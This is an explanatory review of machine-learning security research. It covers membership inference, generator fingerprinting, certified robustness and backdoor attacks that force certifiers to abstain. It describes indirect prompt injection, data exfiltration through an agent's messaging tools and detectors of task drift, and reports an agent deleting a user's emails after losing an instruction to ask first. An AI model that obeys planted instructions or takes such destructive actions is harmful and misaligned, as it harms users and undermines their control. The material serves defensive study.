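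Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how many members an attack identifies while mislabeling very few non-members as members, for example at most one in a thousand. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) found ten times as many members at low false-positive rates. The objection applies to both GAN-Leaks and RelaxLoss. The AUC of 0.68 in GAN-Leaks does not show that an attacker could confidently identify even one face from the training data, and some people could still be exposed when RelaxLoss brings attack accuracy near 50%.

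Calibration has held up better than the averages. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that attacks without it tend to confuse easy non-members with difficult members. Adjusting for each record's difficulty greatly improves the attacks. In *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, Joseph and Hoshen (2026) applied calibration to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step and have largely replaced GANs. They studied versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion after *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller dataset, and used the model before fine-tuning as the reference. On one dataset, the losses of the two versions had a correlation of 0.989, so nearly all the variation came from the difficulty of the image.

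By subtracting one loss from the other on a logarithmic scale, the attack found 97% to 99.8% of members in three datasets at a false-positive rate of 1%. An earlier attack that also had the images' captions found 44% to 65%. A 1% false-positive rate can still produce many errors. If ten of 1,000 candidate photos are members, the attack will find about ten and wrongly flag about ten more.

Often no earlier version of the model is available. For these cases, Joseph and Hoshen compared the model's loss at one noise level with its loss at neighbouring levels, because difficulty changes slowly across levels while memorisation is concentrated in a narrow range. The method identified 62% of members for a model trained on CIFAR-10, but only 12% and 10% for two other datasets. Both attacks need the model's internal losses, which a closed service does not normally provide.

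Fine-tuned models are also easier to attack. Most of a model's training data is used in *pre-training*, the first and much larger stage, and leaves a weaker trace. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier studies for testing mainly on fine-tuned models, or for taking non-members from a different source, which makes them easier to recognise. Their attack needs only generated images. It rewords the caption of a suspected training image, asks the model for new images and checks whether they still resemble the original. If the model has memorised the image, small changes in wording should make little difference. The attack did better than earlier ones, including some that used internal data.

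The evidence is weaker still for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters, which required training many reference models. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Larger models are typically trained on more data with less repetition, so each text affects them less. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some researchers now test for whole datasets instead, by combining many weak signals. That might be enough for a publisher checking for thousands of its articles, but it won't help a person checking for a single medical record.

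### Documents that a model has seen many times

Models that answer questions about scanned documents, such as invoices, may be more vulnerable. Their developers train them on several questions about each document, so the same page is used repeatedly in training. *DocMIA* (Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona and Fritz's group, presents attacks designed against such models. A competitor could use these attacks to find out who a company's suppliers are, and a law firm could use them to check whether a developer trained on its confidential files.

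With white-box access, the attacker trains the model further on each question about a document until its answer is correct and stops improving. The attacker records how far the parameters moved and how many steps this took. A document from the training data should need less adjustment, so the attacker sorts the documents into two groups and treats the group with the smaller changes as training documents. With black-box access, the attacker trains a substitute on the victim model's answers, much as in Knockoff Nets, then examines the substitute in the same way.

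Nguyen and colleagues tested 300 members and 300 non-members for each model. In the best black-box case, the attack classified 82% of the documents correctly, compared with 80.5% for a simpler attack based on the accuracy of the victim model's answers. The advantage was clearer at a low false-positive rate, which is the condition Carlini and colleagues emphasize. At a rate of 3%, the new attack found 23% of the members of that model's training set, compared with 16% for the best simpler attack. It found far fewer members for most other models. In the main experiments, the attacker also knew the exact training questions, which a competitor would usually have to guess.

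### Marking a generator through its training data

Developers can also use the link between training data and outputs to make generated images traceable. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) hid a mark in every training image and found that a GAN trained on those images reproduced the mark in its outputs. Anyone with the right decoder could then recognise a fake and trace it to the model that made it. The paper, by researchers at CISPA, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the University of Maryland, appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2021.

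The mark is a string of 100 bits. The developer first trains an encoder, which hides the string in an image with barely visible changes, together with a decoder, which reads it back. The developer then uses the encoder to mark every training image and trains the GAN on the marked images in the usual way. In almost every test, the decoder recovered 98% or 99% of the bits from generated images, and 93% in the worst case. Marks hidden with older methods did not carry over to the generator, and decoding recovered only about half the bits, as guessing would.

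Yu and colleagues counted an image as generated if at least 75 of the 100 bits decoded from it matched a known mark, which would happen by chance less than once in three million images. In their tests, this rule caught every generated image, never flagged a real photo and always identified which of four models had made an image. The best competing detector, which looked for natural flaws in generated images, was right 82% to 96% of the time. The marks reduced image quality only slightly, raising the FID by at most 3.75.

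Editing can destroy the mark. In images 128 pixels wide, it survived JPEG compression down to a quality setting of 50, cropping to 86 pixels, and mild blur and noise. Beyond those limits, fewer than 75% of the bits matched. The encoder must also stay secret, because someone who had it could produce pairs of marked and unmarked images and train a network to remove the mark. The researchers tested only GANs, so the results do not show whether the mark would carry over to diffusion models. The method also depends on the developer's cooperation, and someone who trains a generator to deceive people has no reason to mark it.

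## Misleading inputs, AI agents and the release of powerful models

The dealer in protected species, who wants the bird service to name a common bird, needs an adversarial example. For a classifier f and a photo x, this is an altered photo x′ with

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer, ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the alteration across the whole photo, and ε is a small limit.

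A developer can test a classifier by attacking it, but even if the attack fails, a stronger one may succeed. *Certified robustness* is a proof that, for a given photo, no alteration below a stated size changes the classifier's answer. A *certifier* is a program that searches for such proofs. If it can't find one, the system *abstains*, giving no answer for that photo and relying on a fallback such as a human operator.

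### Guarantees from noisy copies

Exact proofs are mostly feasible only for small networks. *Randomized smoothing* also works for large ones. The system makes many copies of the photo, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small alteration to the photo can change the vote only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies would get the same answer, that answer is safe against any alteration smaller than

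R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. Because the system can test only a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee is also modest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 0.17 could change one colour value of one pixel by 17% of its range, or every colour value in the image by a tiny amount.

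A self-driving car needs a label for every pixel of a street scene, but the votes for some pixels are split, for example between "car" and "truck". An earlier method, SegCertify, abstains on those pixels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) assign a broader label instead, in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*. Their method first classifies a few noisy copies and compares the votes for the two leading classes at each pixel. The closer the votes are, the broader the label it tries to guarantee, from "bus" to "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". It then tests that label on fresh noisy copies, because reusing the first ones would invalidate the statistics.

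Broad labels are easier to guarantee but less informative, so the researchers also scored how informative each result was. A correct exact label gets 1, and a wrong or missing label gets 0. A correct broad label gets less the more classes it covers, so one that covers six of 19 classes gets about 0.39.

| Image collection | Pixels without a guarantee, SegCertify → new method | Information score |
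|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 7.3% → 5.2% | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| ACDC (driving in adverse conditions) | 21.8% → 16.4% | 0.62 → 0.63 |
| PASCAL-Context (varied scenes) | 20.6% → 16.1% | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 21.7% → 14.2% | 0.52 → 0.54 |

The method abstains on 22% to 35% fewer pixels, but the information score rises by only one or two points, because the additional pixels are few and often get broad labels. Broad labels may still be useful in a self-driving car, where detecting a vehicle is more urgent than identifying its type. Stronger guarantees lower the information score, however. On Cityscapes, doubling R from 0.17 to 0.34 cut the new method's score from 0.90 to 0.44.

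### Forcing a system to abstain

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit abstention, which is meant to be the safe option. The attacker makes the certifier fail to find proofs, since breaking the proofs of a sound certifier is mathematically impossible. The system then keeps abstaining, and the fallback has to handle most inputs. If the fallback is a human operator, the abstentions could overwhelm that person.

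The attack uses a *backdoor*, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. The attacker either gives the victim a trained model that contains the backdoor or secretly adds manipulated examples to the training data. The model passes its tests because the test images lack the trigger. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

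The attacker needs some influence over training, which an ordinary customer of the bird service doesn't have. A company that buys models or collects training images from the web is more exposed. The researchers focused on certifiers that calculate bounds on a network's outputs, so the 95-point figure doesn't directly apply to randomized smoothing.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An attacker may need only ordinary sentences to mislead a language model. The model receives a single stream of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the application has fetched. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to work on.

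*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other document that a model will read. The attacker needs no access to the model itself. The team, from Saarland University, CISPA and the company sequire technology, demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-completion tools and its own test applications. The possible harm depends on what the application can do. A search assistant might give a false summary, while an email assistant might leak private messages or forward the planted instructions to other people. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

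The same mistake can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues simulated an email program and told its model to summarise the user's emails and never to act on requests in them. In one email, a colleague described a team-building event and asked the user to reply with the subject "Confirm". The model sent the reply, although the user had asked only for a summary.

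In the 1990s, attackers could type commands into database fields meant for data, and engineers found ways to keep the two apart. Language models have no such mechanism, so Zverev and colleagues, including Fritz, proposed a way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data.

They give the model a task, such as judging whether a product review is positive or negative, and add an unrelated question, the *probe*: what is a group of crows called? The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered the probe. They run the test once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with it in the data, where it should not. The *separation score* is

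(cases where the answer appears only when the probe is in the instructions) ÷ (all cases where it appears when the probe is in the instructions)

A perfect model would score 100%. The researchers also report *utility*, the share of probes the model answers when it should. They used 9,160 test cases and tried to improve the scores with better prompts and with fine-tuning. Each cell gives separation, then utility:

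| Model | Unmodified | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% / 83% | 95% / 97% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% / 79% | 90% / 83% | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 31% / 86% | 50% / 74% | 98% / 52% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13% / 85% | 31% / 86% | 97% / 69% |
| Gemma-2B | 73% / 37% | 92% / 15% | 95% / 30% |

Larger or newer models were not better at separating instructions from data. Gemma-2B had the highest score among the unmodified models, perhaps because small models struggle to do two tasks at once. Fine-tuning raised separation above 93% for all seven models the researchers fine-tuned, but average utility fell from 68% to 50%.

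The unmodified scores are probably too low, because the researchers put the data in the user's message, where developers train models to follow requests. GPT-4's 95% may be too high, since GPT-4 also helped to write the test cases. Even at that score, it answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The probes were also harmless, whereas an attacker would choose the most persuasive wording.

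Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would require a new model design. Several of them, not including Fritz, later proposed one in *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025). Their model represents the same word by different numbers depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data.

### Detecting a change of task

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and look for signs that a document has given it a new task. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) from Microsoft and CISPA call this change *task drift*. They looked for it in the model's *activations*, the numbers its internal layers compute while it reads.

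The detector records the activations after the model has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read the document. It subtracts the first set from the second and passes the difference to a simple classifier, which predicts whether the document contains instructions. The researchers trained the classifier on harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions, and then tested it on types of attack that were not in the training data.

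On six models, the detector reached an AUC of at least 0.99, so it almost always ranked a document with planted instructions above a clean one. It also worked well in a difficult comparison where both kinds of document contained the same question, as an instruction in one and as part of the prose in the other. For one model, the AUC in that comparison was 0.997 using a late layer but only 0.577 using an early one.

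The detector's AUC fell to 0.934 on a harder private Microsoft test set, which had longer documents, more languages and subtler instructions. A commercial detector trained on similar data scored 0.959. After retraining on that data, the new detector reached 0.989. False alarms could be a problem in practice. When the researchers asked a model to summarise ordinary chatbot conversations, which are full of requests, a second version of their detector gave readings closer to those for planted instructions than to those for clean documents. The readings returned to normal only when the researchers' prompt included an emphatic instruction to ignore any instructions in the text. The method also requires white-box access, so a company that rents a model through an interface can't use it unless the provider runs it for them.

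Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two ways of disguising the planted task, and the detector caught both. Attackers can try other disguises, though, and existing defences make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out, according to *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026).

### Limiting what an agent can do

MATRA, which Fritz co-authored with researchers from KU Leuven and elsewhere, is a method for assessing the risks of an AI agent, assuming that some injections will succeed. An analyst maps the system, asks its owner how bad it would be to lose or expose each asset, draws a tree of the ways an attacker could cause that harm, and rates each one. If an attack needs several steps, the hardest step determines its likelihood. If a step can succeed in several ways, the easiest way determines the likelihood of that step.

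Van hamme and colleagues applied this to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web, send messages and store memories. They imagined a developer who uses it to answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer who wants other customers' data. The customer would have to manipulate the model and then get the data out. They rated this risk 9, the maximum.

Running the agent's commands in a container without network access left the risk rating at 9, because the agent could still send data through its messaging tools. The rating fell to 3 only when the safeguards also restricted who could receive emails and removed suspicious links from the agent's replies. The model remained just as easy to manipulate, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

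The method also covers accidents. Even without an attacker, a badly formed database command from the agent could corrupt every booking, which read-only access would prevent. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured attack rates, but they show which controls still allow harm.

### Systems that keep changing

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) is about agents for which a risk assessment would soon be out of date, since an assessment describes a system at one point in time. The team, which includes Fritz, presented the position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

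They call a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. "Novel" means that if the observer stops learning, there will always be later outputs that are harder to predict. "Learnable" means that observing more of the system's history improves the predictions. Random noise is not open-ended, because observing more of it doesn't make it easier to predict. Fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but the researchers regard agents that store memories or rewrite their own instructions as steps towards them.

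Their main argument is that if some future outputs will always be harder to predict, as this definition implies, a safety test today can't cover everything the system will do later. They cite an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to ask first. They also argue that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximised together, and call for continuous monitoring, limits on consequential actions and mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems.

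The definition implies that some outputs will be surprising but not that any will be harmful, so it does not fully support the argument. A program that invents board games could surprise people indefinitely without hurting anyone. The danger depends on what the system can affect, and Sheth and colleagues accept that art and games need less caution than science or robotics. They also support the three-way trade-off with examples but do not prove it.

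The most serious objection they discuss is that safety measures may not work on such systems, or may restrict them so much that the systems lose their value. They reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly and that early analysis can prevent both harm and hasty regulation later. This answers the worry about excessive caution but doesn't show that the measures would work. If they wouldn't, the only dependable safeguard may be to limit what the system can reach, as in MATRA.

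### Who gets a new model first

Some models are risky because they are good at finding software flaws, which helps both the people who fix flaws and those who exploit them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask when a laboratory should give such a model to each side. Christoph Landolt is a doctoral researcher in Fritz's group, and Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford is again a co-author.

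Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and allow time, often 90 days, to fix it. This works less well when attackers can quickly find the same flaw with AI or work it out from the fix. In idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), Landolt cites figures showing that the time from disclosure to attack fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

In the researchers' game, the laboratory moves first. It can release the model to everyone, give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, or withhold it from both sides. The defender and the attacker then race for 48 weekly rounds. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit, or derive one from the shipped patch, and can then do damage every week until all users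 have installed the patch. Each step except shipping succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. The laboratory wants to minimise the damage, but it also incurs a penalty for each week of delay.

The average probabilities in the paper imply these waiting times for a single flaw, leaving aside exploits derived from patches:

| AI model in use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
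|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview; the attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both attackers and defenders, but attackers gain more because defenders have more steps to complete and users install patches no faster than before. Defenders regain the lead if they get early access to the models.

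In the full game with two flaws, releasing Mythos Preview to everyone gave the defender a score of −13.22, where zero would mean no losses. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 raised the score to −9.47 and cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. The laboratory's best choice was to give defenders a 24-week head start, which achieved most of this gain. Withholding the model from everyone was worse because it also slowed the defender.

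The probabilities are estimates from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who read benchmark results and other evidence. All five were the same language model, GPT-5.1, with different role descriptions, so they may share errors. When the researchers varied the estimates within the panel's range of disagreement, early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which model was new. The range of disagreement may be too narrow if all five estimates are wrong in the same way.

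The length of the head start is much less certain. It was 24 weeks with two flaws but typically 12 with one, and real software has many more flaws. It also depends on the loss caused by delay, which the researchers could not measure, so they chose a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum.

The defender in the game also sees exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates how well a defender would do, but argue that early access would still be best because the benefit comes from having the better model. That is plausible, since the defender has the same perfect view under every release plan, but they did not test a version of the game without that view.

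The most important assumption is that attackers stay one generation behind until the public release. If they steal the model, get it through a careless partner or build an equally good one, the defender loses the head start even though the laboratory has delayed the release. CEPA's *Cybersecurity*, a think-tank commentary, argues that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models. That still allows for a temporary lead, but the lead might be much shorter than 168 days.

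Anthropic tried something similar with Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, it gave about 50 organisations early access, later expanded this to 200, and paused the rollout after a US federal decision barred foreign nationals from using such models. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used its access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before any public release, which suggests that early access can help those who receive it. However, the game has a single defender who gets the model immediately, whereas most software makers were not among the 200. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) raises the concern that those with access may not be able to afford to run the best models on all their software, while an attacker can concentrate on one part of it.
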